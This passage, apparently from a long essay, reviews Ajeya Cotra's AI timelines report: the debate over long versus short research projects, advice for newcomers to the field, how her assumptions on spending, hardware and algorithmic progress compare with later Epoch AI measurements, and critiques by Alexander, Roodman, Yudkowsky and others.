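Muehlhauser also argues for long projects. In a footnote, he says that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically contribute little to strategic understanding, because they can't be thorough enough to persuade people or to support later work. He learns more from projects that take one to five years of full-time work. His example is a series of papers by Saif Khan on the supply chain for computer chips. After the first five papers, Muehlhauser could not tell whether Khan was making real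 progress. By about the eighth, roughly two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the main premises and built a fairly solid case for particular policies.

One commenter found this odd. Khan had published short papers, each good enough to build on, and put together the larger picture afterwards. The commenter thought this was better than setting out to write one long report. Other people can criticize each piece as it appears, and the author learns which ideas are robust before deciding whether a long report is worth writing.

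Muehlhauser agreed that progress can be incremental. But he replied that this works when one author or team carries the context and unwritten knowledge from each paper into the next, and almost never when different authors build on one another's minimal papers.

This reply is a substantial concession on format, because a single author can publish in instalments, as Khan did. Muehlhauser's own examples also fit his threshold poorly. He puts Open Philanthropy's series on AI timelines at about 1,185 pages, but Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, which he also recommends, has about 90.

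Cotra's case partly supports both sides. A short early paper could have reached sceptical academics before GPT-3 did. But a separate paper on horizon length would have meant little to readers who hadn't seen the model in which horizon length matters. Her report did build on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, but he was a colleague, so this fits Muehlhauser's claim about teams.

### Advice for newcomers

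Wiblin asked Cotra what she would say to people who had failed to get a job at Open Philanthropy or thought they had no chance of one. She encouraged them to try the research anyway, since all they need is a desk and a computer. The foundation's recent reports had long lists of open questions, and she knew of people who were already working on some of them. A newcomer could also take up part of a paper from another research institute, make progress on it and post the result on a forum. This might attract an employer's attention, and it would show the newcomer whether they liked the work.

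The work doesn't need to be original. Cotra recommended explaining, in writing or on video, things that other people had said but hadn't explained well. This helps readers, teaches the writer, and shows the kind of thinking that original research needs. In the question session, she said the most important thing she had done herself before joining Open Philanthropy was to follow GiveWell's research closely and learn the ideas of effective altruism well enough to teach them. She did little separate forecasting practice, didn't memorise facts with flashcards, and said virtually all her improvement came from doing her job.

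Less than five months after the episode, Karnofsky's *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) also suggested starting with a published open question or a close critique of an existing argument. He and Cotra worked together, so he may not have taken the idea from the podcast. He guessed that a year of full-time independent work should be enough for someone with an excellent aptitude to show clear promise, and he expected that many people would struggle most with keeping at it.

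MichaelA wrote that he had in effect followed advice like Cotra's and was very happy with what it had done for his career, but people who tried the same thing and gave up are less likely to post about it. Cotra also wanted the world to invest much more in this research. She saw that it was hard for large numbers of people to join quickly because nobody had yet divided most of the work into well-defined problems, an obstacle that a list of open questions doesn't remove.

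## Did this way of working produce a good forecast?

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet, because her median date is still decades away and the world economy is not growing ten times faster than in 2020. But many people who follow AI, including Cotra, now think her dates were too late. Enough data also exist to check three of her four inputs.

### The inputs since 2020

In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox (2025) collected Epoch AI's measurements of how fast these inputs were growing. The table compares them with Cotra's assumptions.

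| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | fourfold a year at first, later 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold a year |
| Computation per dollar | about 1.3-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold a year | about threefold a year |

Cotra forecast spending well. She told 80,000 Hours that the most expensive models of 2020 had used $1–10 million of computation, and that she expected spending to rise steeply to $1–10 billion, then more slowly to 1% of GDP. Her report predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025, according to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a forum post by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train. The same commenter recalled that in 2022 a group of superforecasters,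 people with strong records at predicting events, had expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

Hardware improved at about the rate Cotra assumed or somewhat faster, but her starting estimate was too low. In her 2022 update, she wrote that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which is about eight years of progress at her assumed rate of one doubling every two and a half years. It is too early to judge her ceiling of six more orders of magnitude, which hardware would take about 50 years to reach at that rate, or to know whether spending will level off at 1% of GDP.

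Cotra's biggest miss was algorithmic progress. She assumed that the computation needed for a given performance would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, which imply that it halves every six to eight months. Over five years, a halving time of two and a half years makes algorithms four times as efficient, while a threefold gain each year, which is consistent with those estimates, makes them about 240 times as efficient. She also limited how far algorithms could improve by 2100. For the short-horizon anchor the limit was about a hundredfold, which a threefold gain each year would reach in little more than four years.

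These measurements come from language models, not from a transformative model, and they vary with the method used. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates a rate 20 times higher than Epoch AI's. One commenter objected that the result depended mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. But the dispute is over how much faster progress has been than Cotra assumed.

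Cotra mentioned two papers on the podcast, but her report relied mainly on the one from OpenAI. She chose not to examine the other, Grace's, in detail and used Paul Christiano's summary of it. OpenAI's researchers had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same performance. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, which made her error worse but did not cause most of it, because even OpenAI's rate, with the required computation halving every 16 months, would have given only a 13-fold gain over five years. A reader of Cotra's update pointed out that the OpenAI paper also reported faster progress for some newer kinds of system.

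### Alexander's retrospective

In a February 2026 review of the report, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with expecting the current boom and with seeing that progress would come from more computation and would be smooth enough to measure. He thinks most of the critics who attacked those assumptions turned out to be wrong. But he considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He attributes the error mainly to the report's estimate of algorithmic progress.

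Alexander's case rests on "effective compute", which, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. By Alexander's figures, Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Effective compute takes 18 years to rise by ten orders of magnitude at the slower rate, and less than ten years at the faster rate. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between the two rates, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project."

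Alexander supports this with Crox's work on a later model, from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which extended Cotra's approach. In Davidson's model, spending accelerates as AGI approaches, and AI systems speed up research on hardware and algorithms before they can do everything. Alexander says the model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers.

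Crox's new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admits is hard to ground in evidence. This assumption lowered the computation needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude and moved the date further, to late 2028. About half of the total shift therefore came from the lower computation requirement, the input Cotra had struggled with most.

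### Hard inputs and quick ones

Cotra's own revision also points to the requirement. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and gave it a 15% probability of arriving by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events.

The most important reason Cotra gave was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough. If people would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would get there in one. A model that automates a single field can be smaller and may not need to train on such long tasks, which lowers both the model size and the horizon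 length in her formula.

Cotra also wrote that she hadn't put much thought into her forecasts for algorithms, hardware and spending. She noted in the report that, of the four inputs, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the blogger Nostalgebraist praised her for being open about this but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things."

That criticism seems only partly fair. Estimates of the requirement spanned some 20 orders of magnitude, and no other input was nearly as uncertain, so it deserved most of her attention. It's harder to defend how little time she gave the other inputs. After months of work the requirement was still a matter of judgement, whereas a few more days on the starting price of hardware might have removed a tenfold error.

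More reading would have helped less with algorithmic progress, because there was so little to read. Cotra could have given that input a full probability distribution. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for hardware prices and algorithms. A distribution would have given more weight to early dates and shown how much the answer depended on this input. But the distribution would have had to be very wide to include the later measurements. Christiano's summary of Grace's results gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, and the halving times measured later were much shorter than even 13 months.

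The difficult weeks Cotra spent on her framing did make this error easier to find. People could compare her estimate of algorithmic progress with later data and replace it only because she had separated it from the requirement.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Cotra had hoped people would use the model this way. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and then look for parameters that fit. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but thought that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

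### What reviewers noticed

David Roodman's main criticism of the draft was that Cotra combined her anchors by averaging their probability distributions. If one anchor puts the requirement around 10³¹ operations and another around 10³⁸, the average has a hump at each. Roodman argued that all the anchors were in principle measurements of the same quantity. The standard way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result. If the two humps are equally wide bell curves, this gives a single, narrower curve centred between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵, even if each anchor alone makes that range unlikely.

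Roodman wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile such different answers, rather than apply this rule mechanically. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training: one network's learning, which resembles an animal growing up, and the researchers' search for better designs, which resembles evolution.

When the review appeared on the EA Forum, some readers objected that the anchors were rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model would be like. If so, Cotra was right to average them, since the first such model can't need both a short and a long horizon. The objection seems sound, at least for the horizon anchors. Roodman's question about reconciling the anchors was still useful, but it did not draw attention to the input that later proved least accurate.

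People noticed other weaknesses only after publication. Nostalgebraist attacked the model mainly for depending on steady hardware progress, and added the complaint about algorithms almost as an aside. In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph made a point about the requirement, and Alexander, who had never heard it before, passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far the technology of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph wrote that most of these comparisons had little to do with algorithms and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If he is right, Cotra's evidence for the number hardly depended on the year, even though she had worked hard to tie her definition to 2020.

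### Did the median become Open Philanthropy's view?

In his post about what Open Philanthropy did with the forecast, Yudkowsky said he believed that a median of about 30 years and a low estimate of the danger had controlled the foundation's funding, and that it had promoted these views at the expense of better ones. He asked insiders for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had directed substantial money before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He added that allowing a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 was no defence, and compared it to an expert on a sinking steamship telling the passengers there is a 10% chance of it going down as early as next week.

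Rohin Shah, who had worked at CHAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a 30-year median was a reasonable summary of the foundation's view around 2020. But he didn't think this view had much effect on grants for technical research, because people prefer to act on the possibility of short timelines, where they can have more influence. He also remembered a foundation staff member refusing to share an opinion with him, so that grantees wouldn't adapt their work to it.

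Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action. While overseeing the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he had spent a lot of time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now put the probability of AGI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad.

These are the recollections of people defending work they were involved in or close to. But they fit what Cotra told Filan in 2021, that the foundation's decisions depended more on the next 10 to 20 years than on the median. They are a better defence on funding than on influence. Shah granted that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy's views, though he thought this was due more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Cotra had warned readers that her draft did not represent the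 foundation. Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't have objected if the foundation had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly something to build on.

### One report, with no comparison

Nobody wrote a second report on the same question with similar resources and a different way of working, so it's impossible to tell whether a shorter project, or one with more colleagues, would have produced a more accurate forecast. The available comparisons are rough. The superforecasters did far worse than Cotra on the cost of training, but they were answering many questions and had not spent a year on this one. Kokotajlo came closer to current opinion, but he used her model.

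Present opinion may also be wrong. Cotra's forecast was about economic growth, and another commenter on Yudkowsky's post still thought a median of around 2050 was reasonable for that. His own median was 2045.

The advice is just as hard to test. Most of it comes from Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who drew on many projects, and Cotra did not set out to follow it. Her errors are weak evidence about whether outlines or flexible deadlines work, but better evidence for Karnofsky's narrower warning about researchers who examine a few sub-questions so thoroughly that they have little time for the others.

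### Keeping up with the field

Cotra's doubts about long, careful forecasts seem more justified now than they did in 2021. Her report took about 16 months from the start of the main work to release. At the rate Alexander gives, effective compute grows more than twentyfold in that time.

Her later forecasts show how quickly the numbers go out of date. In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote work "probably in the early 2030s". This is a different milestone from transformative AI, but she thought such systems might be running the factories that make their own chips a year or two later. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the rest of that year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". Her predictions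 for 2025 had also been wrong in both directions, somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

Other forecasters now revise their work more often. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), AI Futures Project said it would update its forecasts regularly as new evidence came in, but the second-quarter update was late because the group had been rushing to finish another publication.

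The structure of Cotra's model has lasted better than her numbers. Davidson, Crox and Alexander all kept her division into a requirement, algorithms, hardware and spending. When better measurements appeared, Crox could enter them into Davidson's version without working out the framework again.
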